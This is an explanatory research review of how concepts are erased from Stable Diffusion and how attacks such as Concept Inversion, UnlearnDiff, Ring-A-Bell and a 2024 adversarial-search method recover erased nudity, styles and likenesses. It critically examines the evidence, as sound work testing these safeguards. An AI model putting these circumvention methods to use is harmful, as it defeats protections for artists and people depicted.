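# Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models: a transferable test of whether erased concepts are gone

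## How concepts were erased from image generators, and the first signs that they came back (2022 to 2023)

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a particular concept, which can be anything it is able to depict, such as an object, an artist's style, a person's likeness or a kind of content. Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. In 2023 several groups published erasure methods for it and reported that the chosen concepts had disappeared from its output. By the end of the year, other groups had brought many of those concepts back. In April 2024, *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that a researcher can prepare on the original model, without access to the erased one.

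### How Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into an image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, z, and can expand z back into a nearly identical image. A second network, called a U-Net, works only on z and learns to predict random noise that has been mixed into it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise over many steps and expands the result into an image.

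The prompt steers each prediction. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed dictionary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. A text encoder then turns the embeddings into one encoding per token, which also reflects the surrounding tokens. These encodings enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, one matrix turns each encoding into a "key" and another turns it into a "value". The layer compares the keys with the features of the half-finished picture to produce an attention map, which gives the weight of each token in each region. It then mixes in the values according to those weights.

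The training loss is

E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, text, t)‖²

Here t is the noise step, z_t is the compressed image with that step's noise mixed in, and ε is the noise added during training. "Text" is the text encoder's output. ε_θ is the noise the U-Net predicts, and θ is the U-Net's weights. The squared double bars give the squared distance between the predicted and added noise, and E averages it over images with their captions, noise samples and steps. Ordinary training lowers this loss by changing θ. Several of the tests described below lower the same loss, or a similar one, by changing the text input.

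### Why developers edit a finished model

Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images scraped from the web, including explicit pictures and the work of living artists. Its first release came with a filter that blanked out explicit output, but the code was public, so users could switch the filter off. The developers then tried filtering the training data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of its images, about half the 796 found for version 1.4.

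In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) considered another case, in which an artist asks to opt out after training has ended. No developer can retrain a large model for every such request, but editing the finished weights takes minutes or less.

### Four erasure methods

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, uses the original model as its own teacher and needs no images. A frozen copy of the model predicts the noise in the same half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the name pulls the picture. ESD then trains a second copy so that, when it receives the name c, it predicts

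ε_original(z_t, t) − η[ε_original(z_t, c, t) − ε_original(z_t, t)]

with η setting the strength. The name now pushes the picture away from the concept. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and acts mainly when the name appears in the prompt, so that erasing Van Gogh leaves other painters almost untouched. ESD-u changes the other layers instead. It works more broadly, and it also took features of Van Gogh's style out of images in other painters' styles.

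Concept Ablation (CA), by Kumari and colleagues, overwrites the target with a broader "anchor" concept, so Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, becomes any cat, and a Van Gogh painting becomes a painting. The training target for a prompt containing "Grumpy Cat" is the model's own prediction for the same prompt with "cat" instead. Kumari and colleagues tried changing the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the text embeddings alone, or the whole U-Net. A small misspelling of the name could bring the cat back when only the embeddings were changed, but the cross-attention version withstood misspellings.

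*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FMN, a method that works directly on the attention maps. FMN finds the concept's tokens in the prompt, adds up the squared values of their attention maps, and adjusts the U-Net to shrink that sum. The concept's name then has little weight in any region of the picture. Unlike CA, FMN does not steer the name towards a chosen substitute. It can take as few as 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds. *Forget-Me-Not* defines forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents". This definition concerns only the link between word and image, so a network could meet it and still be able to draw the concept.

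Unified Concept Editing (UCE) dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers from a formula. For each old matrix W_old, they look for the matrix W that minimizes

Σ_erase ‖W c_i − W_old c*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

Each c_i is the encoding of a name to erase, c* is the encoding of a substitute such as "art", and each c_j is the encoding of a name to preserve. The first sum makes the erased name produce what the substitute used to produce. The second keeps the preserved names producing what they did before. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. UCE could erase about 100 artists at once before image quality suffered.

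Newer methods have joined these four. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups UCE with MACE as closed-form edits. MACE is a later method that can remove up to 100 concepts with less memory. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still used ESD, CA and UCE for comparison.

All four methods identify the concept to erase by its name. ESD trains the model to steer away from what the name would produce, CA retrains the model's response to prompts that contain the name, FMN suppresses attention to its tokens, and UCE redirects its encoding. Where a concept has no clear name, FMN can use a learned embedding instead. None of the four penalizes the model for drawing the concept in response to some other input. For example, the sums in the UCE formula run over a list of names and put no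 direct constraint on what W does to a vector unlike any of their encodings. ESD-u is a partial exception because it changes layers that do not take in the prompt, although its training signal still comes from the name.

The early claims were stronger than this justifies. In the abstract of the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their project page was more careful and called the method "not easy to circumvent".

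### Textual Inversion and Concept Inversion

The tool that put these claims in doubt came from work on personalization. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, wanted people to be able to ask a generator for their own cat or a favorite toy, which no dictionary word picks out. Their technique, Textual Inversion, starts from three to five pictures of the thing and a placeholder word in neutral sentences such as "A photo of S*". It then minimizes the ordinary training loss on those pictures, but with the U-Net and the text encoder frozen. Only the placeholder's embedding, v, may change:

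v* = arg min_v E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, text(v), t)‖²

The result is a list of numbers, called an embedding, that works like a word even though it need not match a real one. A user can put it in a new prompt to get the same object on a beach or in an oil painting. A single embedding captured fine details, such as the color pattern of a teapot, that human captions of up to 30 words left out.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied this technique to erased models and called the result Concept Inversion. They suspected that erasure amounted to "input filtering", which stops the usual words from producing a concept but leaves the network able to draw it. If so, some other embedding should still produce the concept, and a search on the erased model should find it.

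They tried this on all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Five of these change the model's weights (ESD, UCE, FMN, CA and Selective Amnesia). The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, leave the weights alone and steer the model during generation. Plain Textual Inversion was enough for the first five, but the two steering methods needed an adapted version of the search. They used a standard image classifier to detect ten easily recognized classes of object, such as parachutes, churches and golf balls, and a celebrity detector to identify two film actors. The figures below are restoration rates, the percentage of generated images in which the classifier detected the erased concept.

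| Model | Objects, by name | Objects, by learned embedding | Identities, by name | Identities, by learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| FMN | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| CA | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Average of all seven methods | 9.89 | 57.94 | 8.15 | 67.13 |

The average for objects rose from 9.89% to 57.94%, and the average for identities rose from 8.15% to 67.13%. (Pham and colleagues report the 67.13% figure, but their seven results for identities average closer to 65.6%.) For artists' styles, human judges rated each image from 1 to 5 for its likeness to the real artist's work. The mean rating rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the learned embedding.

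These results partly confirmed the erasure papers' claims. Models edited with ESD, UCE, FMN or CA rarely produced the erased concept when a user typed its name. But when only the input was changed, the same models produced the concept about half the time or more.

Pham and colleagues concluded that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", but their detailed results do not fully support this. On the FMN models, the learned embedding brought back parachutes in 93.4% of images, but chain saws in only 0.2% and churches and English springers (a breed of spaniel) in none. FMN could have removed those three concepts or damaged the model, or the search for an embedding could have stopped too early. We can't tell which from the figures alone. Pham and colleagues also ran control experiments on whether Textual Inversion can produce concepts that a model never learned, and they report that the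 embeddings work on the original model too.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had considered deleting a concept's tokens from the dictionary, but rejected the idea because inversion could recover the concept, meaning the model had not really forgotten it. Inversion now recovered many of the concepts erased by their own method, FMN.

Concept Inversion is a white-box test, in which the tester can use the erased model's weights to optimize the input. Pham and colleagues assumed that the tester also knows the erasure method and can find example images, but may not alter the model. In Han and colleagues' black-box setting, the tester has access to the original model during the optimization, but not to the erased model or its erasure method.

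### Two tests that use real words

Two other tests from October 2023 looked for prompts made of ordinary tokens. Han and colleagues later used both as comparisons.

UnlearnDiff (called UnlearnDiffAtk in *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) puts three to five extra tokens in front of the original prompt. It searches for tokens that minimize the erased model's usual noise-prediction error on a target image showing the erased concept. The erased model can serve as its own classifier because the better it predicts the noise in the image under a prompt, the more likely that prompt is as a label for the image. The search needs access to a model's weights, so this is also a white-box test.

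With 50 prompts in the style of Van Gogh, the extra tokens raised the share of images for which a style classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh from 2% to 32% on ESD, from 10% to 56% on FMN and from 12% to 77% on CA. The share rose from 62% to 94% on UCE, but the starting 62% suggests that this erasure had hardly worked.

In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) construct prompts to test concept erasure using only a text encoder, without the erased model or the original one. They collect pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, such as whether the scene is violent, and average the differences between the paired encodings to get a direction that represents the concept. They add this direction to the encoding of an ordinary prompt, then search for a string of real tokens whose encoding is close to the sum.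 Because this does not require running an image generator, they could try the prompts on commercial services such as Midjourney as well as on erased models. They report that the prompts raised the success rate by more than 30% for most erasure methods. Their experiments covered two broad concepts, nudity and violence.

A search over real tokens is more limited than a search over embeddings, because the dictionary is finite and each token in it has one fixed embedding. With a handful of tokens, a tester can reach only the points that combinations of dictionary entries produce, whereas Concept Inversion can place its embedding anywhere in between. This limit affects UnlearnDiff, which first optimizes continuous values and then has to replace them with real tokens. The replacement can lose what the optimization gained.

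The restriction to real tokens probably matters little for a broad concept such as "dog", which many phrases suggest. It matters much more for one person's face, because a few words seldom single out a face without the name, which the erasure has disabled. Han and colleagues say that both prompt-level tests work poorly on narrow concepts because tokens are discrete. Real tokens do have a practical advantage, since anyone can type them into a service that accepts only text.

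### The gap in early 2024

At the start of 2024, Concept Inversion was the test that recovered the widest range of concepts. It required the erased model's weights, so when those were secret, only the developer could run it. It also needed a new search for each newly erased model.

An embedding found for one erased model often didn't work on another. When Han and colleagues ran Concept Inversion on a model from which CA had erased Van Gogh's style, the embedding they found restored the style in 44% of that model's images. The same embedding restored it in 26% of images from the UCE model, 3% from the ESD model and 1% from the FMN model. Ring-A-Bell did not need model weights, but it was limited to real tokens. No published test could use embeddings beyond those of real tokens without depending on the erased model.

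## The April 2024 method: searching for an embedding that works on models it has never seen

Han and colleagues try to fill this gap with a method they call adversarial search. It finds an embedding that produces the concept, trains a working copy of the original model to ignore that embedding, and then searches for another that still produces the concept. The examples below use a harmless concept, the English springer.

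### What the tester has and lacks

The tester has the original model's weights, some images of the concept, and a way to insert an embedding into the erased model's prompt after the search.

Han and colleagues call the setting black-box because the erased model and its erasure method are unavailable during the search. The term usually describes a different setting. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an attacker with "query-only access", who can send prompts to a model and look at the results. The April 2024 paper's condition is stricter during the search, when the tester sends no queries, but afterwards the tester must insert a list of numbers where a word's embedding would normally go. A public service that accepts only typed text doesn't allow this, because no typed word has that embedding. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more exact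 name, "surrogate-based black-box", where a surrogate is a model that the tester can use in place of the one under test.

This narrows the cases where the method helps. If anyone can download the erased model, a tester can insert an embedding, but can also run Concept Inversion directly on the weights. The new method is more useful when a service keeps its weights secret but lets users upload embeddings, or when an auditor wants to check many erased versions of one model without running a new search for each.

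The erased model must also be derived from the original model that the tester used, because an embedding made for one text encoder has no particular meaning in another. ESD, UCE and FMN meet this condition, as does CA when it edits only the cross-attention layers. These methods change the U-Net but not the text encoder, so each U-Net receives the same encoding of a given embedding.

### Why an ordinary learned embedding transfers badly

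A simpler approach is to run Textual Inversion on the original model with photographs of springers, then give the resulting embedding to a model with the breed erased. This is unreliable, though it should work if erasure disabled only the name. For everyday objects such as cats and trucks, Weng and colleagues restored the concept this way in 41% of images from ESD models and 36% from UCE models, compared with about 90% using embeddings learned on the erased models themselves.

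The likely reason is that the embedding ends up too close to the concept's own word. An erasure method cannot change the response to a name without also changing the response to similar inputs. For example, UCE's new matrices act on every encoding, so they redirect the encoding of "English springer" and those close to it in nearly the same way. Nothing steers Textual Inversion away from this region when it runs on the original model, because nothing there has been disabled yet.

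Whether a learned embedding counts as close to its starting word depends on where one measures the distance. At the input of the text encoder, ordinary Textual Inversion already moves far from the word. Pang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Initialization for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found that embeddings learned on Stable Diffusion 2.1 could grow to 100 times the length of their starting word embedding, and that their direction also changed. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, report similar results, mainly for a larger model called SDXL. The learned embeddings often had lengths above 20, compared with about 0.4 for real words, and one learned from pictures of a cat had turned away from "cat" and "kitten".

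Pang and colleagues found that the encoder's layers gradually changed the length and direction of the embeddings, until the output for the learned embedding resembled the output for the starting word. UCE, CA and ESD-x edit the layers that receive this output. An embedding can therefore be far from a word in the dictionary but close to it by the time it reaches the edited layers.

This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. Neither group worked mainly with version 1.4, and Pang and colleagues started from a general word such as "face", whereas an erasure method would target a specific name. Kim and colleagues also found that very long embeddings turn less as they pass through the encoder, by about 21 degrees per block of layers on average, compared with 34 degrees for embeddings kept at a normal length, so some of the original distance may survive.

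### The low-density hypothesis

Han and colleagues hypothesize that transferable embeddings lie in low-density regions of the embedding space, farther from the area that erasure targets. The idea is that many points in this space can make the model draw a springer. Each erasure method disables a different set of points around the name, so a point far from the name is more likely to still work after any of them.

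Han and colleagues support this with a scatter plot of embeddings learned for one person's identity on several models. The embeddings from each model form a separate cluster, which fits the observation that an embedding learned on one model often fails on another. The plot is weaker evidence about density, because it shows where searches ended but not how well an embedding from a sparse region would transfer. It also compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, and they do not name the method. Some common methods, such as t-SNE, can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

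Density also depends on how distance is measured, so the same region could be sparse by one measure and crowded by another. When Kim and colleagues looked up the dictionary entries nearest to "apple" by straight-line distance, they got unrelated strings of letters. When they compared only directions, they got "apples", "fruit" and "peach".

In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later learned embeddings that were weighted sums of ordinary word embeddings, and these also transferred between erased models. This suggests that transfer may depend more on associations with related words than on distance. It does not refute the hypothesis, because such a sum can still lie far from any single word.

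If the hypothesis is right, embeddings that transfer are probably harder to combine with other instructions. Gal and colleagues found that embeddings far from those of real words were much harder to combine in this way, though they captured their target in more detail. Given a prompt for a springer on a beach, the model might produce the springer without the beach. A test that only checks whether the concept appears would not detect this failure.

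### Two alternating steps

The method starts from this objective:

min_v max_θ E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, text(v), t)‖²

The expression inside is the usual noise-prediction error on images of the concept, with the embedding v in the prompt. θ denotes the surrogate's weights, which start as a copy of the original model's. The inner maximization adjusts θ to make v useless for predicting the noise in a picture of a springer, while the outer minimization adjusts v to remain useful anyway. The maximization stands in for the real erasure method, which the tester does not know.

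Taken literally, the objective has no useful solution. With no limit on the weights, a network can make its predictions as bad as it likes for any v, so no embedding can win. The algorithm does something more modest by taking turns:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed and fit an embedding to the images, as in Textual Inversion. Add the result to a set of candidates.
2. Keep that embedding fixed and train the surrogate to treat it like the neutral prompt "a photo of". Then return to step 1.

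The first embedding found for the springer will probably behave much like the breed's name. After the surrogate's training, a prompt with this embedding produces a photo of nothing in particular. The search then has to find another embedding that still yields springers, and further training makes the surrogate ignore that one too. If each round also disables the surrounding region, as the proximity explanation implies, later candidates should come from parts of the space that an ordinary search would not reach.

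Each candidate has worked on a surrogate that had already been trained not to respond to the earlier ones. None has kept working after the next round of training, which targets it directly. The procedure yields a varied set of embeddings, but only an experiment can show whether any of them work on a model edited with ESD or FMN.

The same alternation can serve as a defense. Srivatsan and colleagues repeatedly erase a concept and search for embeddings that bring it back, then use the collected embeddings to erase the concept from the original model in one final round of training. They return to the original model because repeated rounds alone can damage a model's ability to generate other things. The surrogate in the April 2024 method could deteriorate in the same way, and later searches may then find embeddings that work only on the damaged network.

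### Replacing the maximization

Even a single round of direct maximization can damage closely related concepts. Kumari and colleagues tried erasing concepts by raising the training loss on pictures of them, with a cap on the loss and a penalty for changing the weights. Despite these limits, erasing the film robot R2-D2 changed pictures of another robot, BB-8, more than CA did.

Han and colleagues avoid direct maximization with a relaxation, which replaces a hard problem with an easier one. It involves three quantities for the same half-finished picture: ε, the noise added to it; ε_θ, the surrogate's prediction with v in the prompt; and ε̃, the surrogate's prediction with the prompt "a photo of". By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never greater than the length of a detour through a third:

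‖ε − ε̃‖ ≤ ‖ε − ε_θ‖ + ‖ε_θ − ε̃‖

Writing d for the distance on the left and rearranging gives

‖ε − ε_θ‖ ≥ d − ‖ε_θ − ε̃‖

The left side is now the error that the surrogate is supposed to increase. The right side is a lower bound on that error, and it rises as the two predictions move closer together. If d is 5 and the predictions are 2 apart, the error must be at least 3. If training brings them to within 1 of each other, the error must be at least 4. Training has a natural end point, at which v has exactly the same effect as "a photo of" and the error equals d.

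This is close to what CA does to a real word, with "a photo of" as the anchor. The method also saves memory the way CA does. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model, so it has to hold two large networks at once. CA and the April 2024 method use the network under training for both predictions and apply a "stop-gradient" to the reference prediction, ε̃, so that training treats ε̃ as a constant when updating the weights. Without the stop-gradient, training could also bring the two predictions together by changing the wrong one, making "a photo of" produce springers.

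### Where the argument is incomplete

A higher lower bound does not by itself mean a higher error. In the example, the error could be anywhere from 3 to 7 before training and from 4 to 6 after it, so it could have fallen from 7 to 6. This is unlikely in practice, since the previous step chose v to make the error small, but the inequality doesn't rule it out.

The bound is also useful only if d is large, and Han and colleagues do not show that it is. The prediction for "a photo of" may be fairly accurate even for a picture of a springer, because the network receives the half-finished picture as well as the prompt. If d were 0.5, perfect training would guarantee an error of only 0.5. The erasing step may still work, since an embedding that acts just like "a photo of" no longer produces springers in particular. But it would work mainly because the two predictions match, with little contribution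 from the large error that the objective is meant to produce.

ε̃ can also drift, because the stop-gradient holds it constant only during the calculation of each update. The update then changes weights that both prompts share, so the next reference prediction may differ. Suppose training narrows the gap between the two predictions from 2 to 1, but d falls from 5 to 3 over the same period. The lower bound then drops from 3 to 2, even though the training loss has improved.

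Kumari and colleagues explicitly made the same simplification, assuming that the model's response to the anchor concept would stay similar during training. They also added the ordinary training loss on anchor images, which helps keep that response stable. The algorithm of Han and colleagues has no such term, and it runs repeated rounds of erasure on the surrogate.

### Choosing a candidate, and the ablation

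The search returns a set of candidates, but Han and colleagues give no rule, in the paper or its appendix, for which one a tester should use. The surrogate is little help in choosing, because each candidate worked on it when the search found that candidate, and the next round then trained the surrogate not to respond to it.

One option is to try all the candidates on the erased model and keep the best. This is reasonable for developers checking their own model, since a single working embedding is enough to show that the erasure is incomplete. But it weakens the black-box claim, because the tester is using the erased model to select the input. If each of 20 candidates had an independent 10% chance of working on a given model, trying them all would raise the chance of success to 88%. A tester could avoid the problem by choosing a candidate on an erased model they made themselves, then reporting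 results on a model edited with a different method.

To test what the adversarial search contributes, Han and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method. Without the search, they used embeddings from plain Textual Inversion on the original model. These mostly failed to restore a person's identity on the erased models. With the search, they found embeddings that worked, but they scored the candidates on the erased models themselves. The ablation therefore shows that the search can produce embeddings that transfer, but not that a tester could pick one out in advance. A stricter comparison would also give plain Textual Inversion the same number of attempts from different starting points, since the best of many attempts will usually beat a single one.

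The CA model was the exception, as plain embeddings did restore the identity there. CA may have disabled a smaller region around the name than the other methods did, so an embedding could fall outside it without being far from the name.

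## What the 2024 experiments found

Han and colleagues tested their embeddings on versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 edited with ESD, UCE, FMN and CA. The concepts included broad objects such as dogs and cars, a single dog breed, painters' styles, the likenesses of individual public figures, and nudity. They checked the generated images with a separate classifier for each type of concept. For comparison, they ran UnlearnDiff, Ring-A-Bell and several variants of Concept Inversion, each using an embedding learned on a different erased model.

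"Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models" used the ESD-x version of ESD for every concept except nudity, so most of its experiments cover four ways of interfering with the network's cross-attention layers.

Han and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of images behind each rate. The rounding of their figures is consistent with about 100 or 200 images for each model and concept, and about 140 for nudity. By comparison, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images for each object and identity. With 100 images, a true rate of 50% could easily be measured as 40% or 60%.

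### Average restoration rates

The table gives restoration rates in percent, averaged over the four erased models. The third column shows the highest average among the earlier methods for each concept.

| Concept | No attack | Best earlier method | Adversarial search | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 23.3 | 87.8 | 94.5 | 6.7 |
| English springer | 17.8 | 33.5 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 6.3 |
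| Nudity | 17.2 | 53.5 | 64.9 | 11.4 |
| Barack Obama | 0.0 | 37.5 | 55.5 | 18.0 |

Adversarial search had the highest average in all five rows. Its lead was largest for Obama, which fits the argument that a single person's face is hard to reach with real words or with an embedding tuned to one erased model. But for another person, the actress Emma Watson, it led the best earlier method by under four points (66.4% against 62.6%). For cars, it led by half a point, with both methods near 97%, which left almost no room for improvement.

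Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. If each average rests on 400 images, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 7 points between two methods with rates near 50%. With 800 images, the figure is about 5 points. The gaps for Obama, nudity and springers are larger than that. The gap for dogs is also larger than chance would easily produce, because rates close to 100% vary less. Van Gogh is borderline, and the gaps for Emma Watson and cars could be noise.

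These margins cover only variation between images. A second run of the search would find a different embedding, which might transfer better or worse, and Han and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

### English springers, and erasures that had already failed

For the English springer, results varied widely among the four models. Adversarial search restored the breed in 90% of images from the FMN model, 47% from the UCE model, 21% from the CA model and 13% from the ESD model.

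The 90% is misleading because the FMN model already produced springers in 69% of images before any attack. Its erasure had failed, so a high rate on this model is weak evidence that an embedding can recover an erased concept. Without FMN, the average for adversarial search falls from 42.8% to 27.0%. That is still far above the 0.7% for the other three models when prompted with the breed's name, so the embedding did bring springers back.

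On the same three models, three variants of Concept Inversion, an earlier method, averaged between 28% and 29%, slightly above the new method, adversarial search. The new method's lead over those variants on springers came entirely from the model on which the erasure had not worked.

Pham and colleagues' FMN model, by contrast, produced no springers even with a learned embedding, so the two groups evidently had very different models under the same name. Pham and colleagues note that FMN came with training scripts only for identities, so they adapted its public code to train models for other concepts. Because FMN's training is so short, a small change in the stopping point or learning rate might determine whether it erases a breed, barely affects it or damages the network.

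Other objects show the same inconsistency. When Zhang and colleagues, who developed UnlearnDiff, tested FMN models with ordinary prompts, they found the erased object in 52% of images for churches, 46% for parachutes, 42% for tench (a fish) and 40% for garbage trucks. Pham and colleagues found rates between 0% and 6.4% for the same objects. Zhang and colleagues used 50 sentences written by GPT-4 for each object, while Pham and colleagues used only "A photo of a" and the name, but this difference probably doesn't explain gaps of 34 to 52 points.

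FMN had also failed on nudity. Han and colleagues reused an FMN model from Zhang and colleagues and measured a rate of 56% before any attack. That result accounts for most of the 17.2% average in the table, as the other three models averaged about 4%. Zhang and colleagues had reported 88% for the same FMN model, so the measured rate also depends on the prompts or the detector settings. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of detector and found that FMN had almost no effect, with a rate of 33.9% against 35.6% for the original model.

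Pham and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how much a tester loses by working without the erased model. They learned each embedding on the model under test and restored springers in 69.6% of images for UCE, 48.2% for ESD and 32.6% for CA, an average of 50.1%. Adversarial search, which never uses the erased model during its search, reached a little over half that average. The comparison is loose because the two groups made their erased models separately, but a loss of this size is plausible for such a method.

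### Embeddings learned on another erased model

On the UCE model with Obama erased, a Concept Inversion embedding learned on the ESD model restored his likeness in 67% of images, compared with 39% for adversarial search. So an ordinary embedding can transfer well between some pairs of methods, though the Van Gogh embedding learned on a CA model hardly worked on ESD or FMN.

In the black-box setting, a tester who has the original model can use the public ESD code to erase Obama from a copy, run Concept Inversion on that copy and try the result on someone else's model. Like adversarial search, this procedure needs no access to the model under test until the end, but it is simpler because one real erasure replaces the repeated rounds of training.

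However, the tester would have to know which erasure method to use for the copy. Averaged over all four models, no Concept Inversion variant exceeded 37.5% for Obama, compared with 55.5% for adversarial search. The comparison in the table is also tilted toward the earlier methods, because the best one for each concept was picked after the results were known. Concept Inversion also benefits when its average includes the model on which the tester learned the embedding, since the test is white-box on that model. Adversarial search led on Obama despite these advantages, which is the best evidence in the experiments that it adds something.

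A tester could instead use the computation that adversarial search needs to learn embeddings on self-made ESD, UCE and CA models, then try each embedding. Han and colleagues' results do not show which approach would work better.

### Why UnlearnDiff scored near zero

UnlearnDiff restored almost no styles or identities in Han and colleagues' experiments, although its developers had used it to restore Van Gogh's style in models made with the same four erasure methods.

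The likely explanation is a difference in protocol. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 50 prompts, directly on the erased model being tested. Each search took about 39 minutes. They kept the prompt's original wording and random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), and their success count included prompts that had worked before the attack. Their result therefore measures how often some short addition to a given prompt can make a given model produce the erased concept. There is no obvious reason for tokens tuned this closely to work with other starting noise or on another model, whereas an embedding that represents a concept is meant to work in many images.

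UnlearnDiff can also recover identities when it runs as a white-box test. Xiang and colleagues tried it on an ESD model from which they had erased the singer Taylor Swift. The erasure was weak, since her name alone still produced her likeness in 38% of cases. UnlearnDiff raised the rate to 98%, and Concept Inversion reached 76% on the same model.

For Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues list the same UnlearnDiff rates on ESD, FMN and CA as Zhang and colleagues, and may have taken them from that paper. Their rates for Concept Inversion are far lower than those for UnlearnDiff, at 8%, 18% and 14%. Han and colleagues' rate for Concept Inversion on their own CA model was about three times as high, and the two methods rank in opposite order in the two papers. The near-zero scores Han and colleagues report for UnlearnDiff are fair evidence that it works poorly in the transfer setting, but not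 that it is a weak test of erased models in general.

### What the embedding loses on the original model

If the low-density hypothesis is right, a search that moves away from the concept's own word may find an embedding that represents the concept less well. Han and colleagues' results for Monet's style are consistent with this. With Monet's name in the prompt, the classifier detected the style in 100% of images from the original, unedited model. With the embedding from adversarial search, it detected the style in 50% of images from the same model and in 9% to 29% of images from the erased models.

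Nothing had been erased from the original model, so the drop from 100% to 50% must come from the embedding itself. The lower rates on erased models should therefore be compared with 50%. A rate of 29% is more than half of what the embedding achieves without erasure. A tester who saw only the 29% might conclude that the erasure had removed most of the model's ability to paint like Monet, when much of the shortfall came from the test.

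Distance from the word may explain only part of the loss, because ordinary learned embeddings also produce a concept less often than its name does. Xiang and colleagues ran Concept Inversion on the original model, where it amounts to plain Textual Inversion. The learned embeddings produced Van Gogh's style in 60% of images, compared with 76% for the name, and Taylor Swift in 84%, compared with 100%. Both losses are 16 points, while the Monet embedding lost 50. Because the concepts differ, the extra loss can't confidently be attributed to adversarial search. Testing both kinds of embedding for Monet on the original model would separate the two effects.

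### How far the classifiers can be trusted

All these rates depend on automatic classifiers, and later work has found both false negatives and false positives in their results. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several classifiers that are common in this research. ResNet-50, a standard object classifier, missed about 30% of the parachutes and 24% of the churches in generated images, but almost never reported one that was absent. NudeNet, which Han and colleagues used to detect nudity, missed between 43% and 50% of the images that contained it, but almost all of its detections were correct. A widely used style classifier worked well on paintings like those in its training data, but often missed Van Gogh's style in generated images.

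On this evidence, the published restoration rates would be too low. But two papers from late 2026 suggest that some images may have been wrongly counted as restored. *VisualErase* reports that NudeNet often flags censored or harmless pictures. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts a NudeNet detection only when its confidence score is at least 0.8, because lower thresholds produce many false positives. Han and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6. Identity detectors also produce false positives. Xiang and colleagues found no recognizable likeness of Taylor Swift in eight images that a celebrity detector had labeled as her after attacks on their own erased model.

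The two sets of findings may both be right, because the test images were different. Liu and colleagues used real photographs and images from an unedited model, where the concept is usually either obvious or absent. Erased models under attack can produce distorted faces and half-covered figures, which are harder for a detector to classify.

For styles, the results also depend on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues' 32% for UnlearnDiff on the ESD model counts only the classifier's top prediction. When they accepted Van Gogh anywhere in the top three, the rate was 76%. A difference of a few points between two methods is small compared with such effects. Classifier errors are less likely to distort the ranking when the same classifier scores every method, unless one method tends to produce the ambiguous images that the classifier gets wrong.

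### How much transfer the numbers establish

For Obama, the four models produced no detectable likeness from his name, but the embedding found by adversarial search produced one in an average of 55.5% of images. The search must have restored his likeness on at least three of the models, since 100% on two and none on the others would average only 50%. For the springer, it worked on all three models where the erasure had been effective, though in only 13% of images for ESD. These increases are too large to attribute to chance, and classifier errors could explain them only if they were very common and specific to the attacked images.

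Embeddings found without access to an erased model can restore a concept across several erasure methods. Their reliability is less certain, because the rates vary widely between models and a tester has no rule for choosing a candidate in advance. How much adversarial search contributes also depends on the case, since Concept Inversion transferred about as well on the three springer erasures that worked.

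The four methods are also a narrow sample. All the models derive from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and outside the nudity tests the erasures act mainly on the link between text and image. An embedding that avoids one such edit has a good chance of avoiding another that targets the same name in the same layers. Success against all four is much weaker evidence that an embedding would work against a method that changes how the network draws the concept under any prompt.

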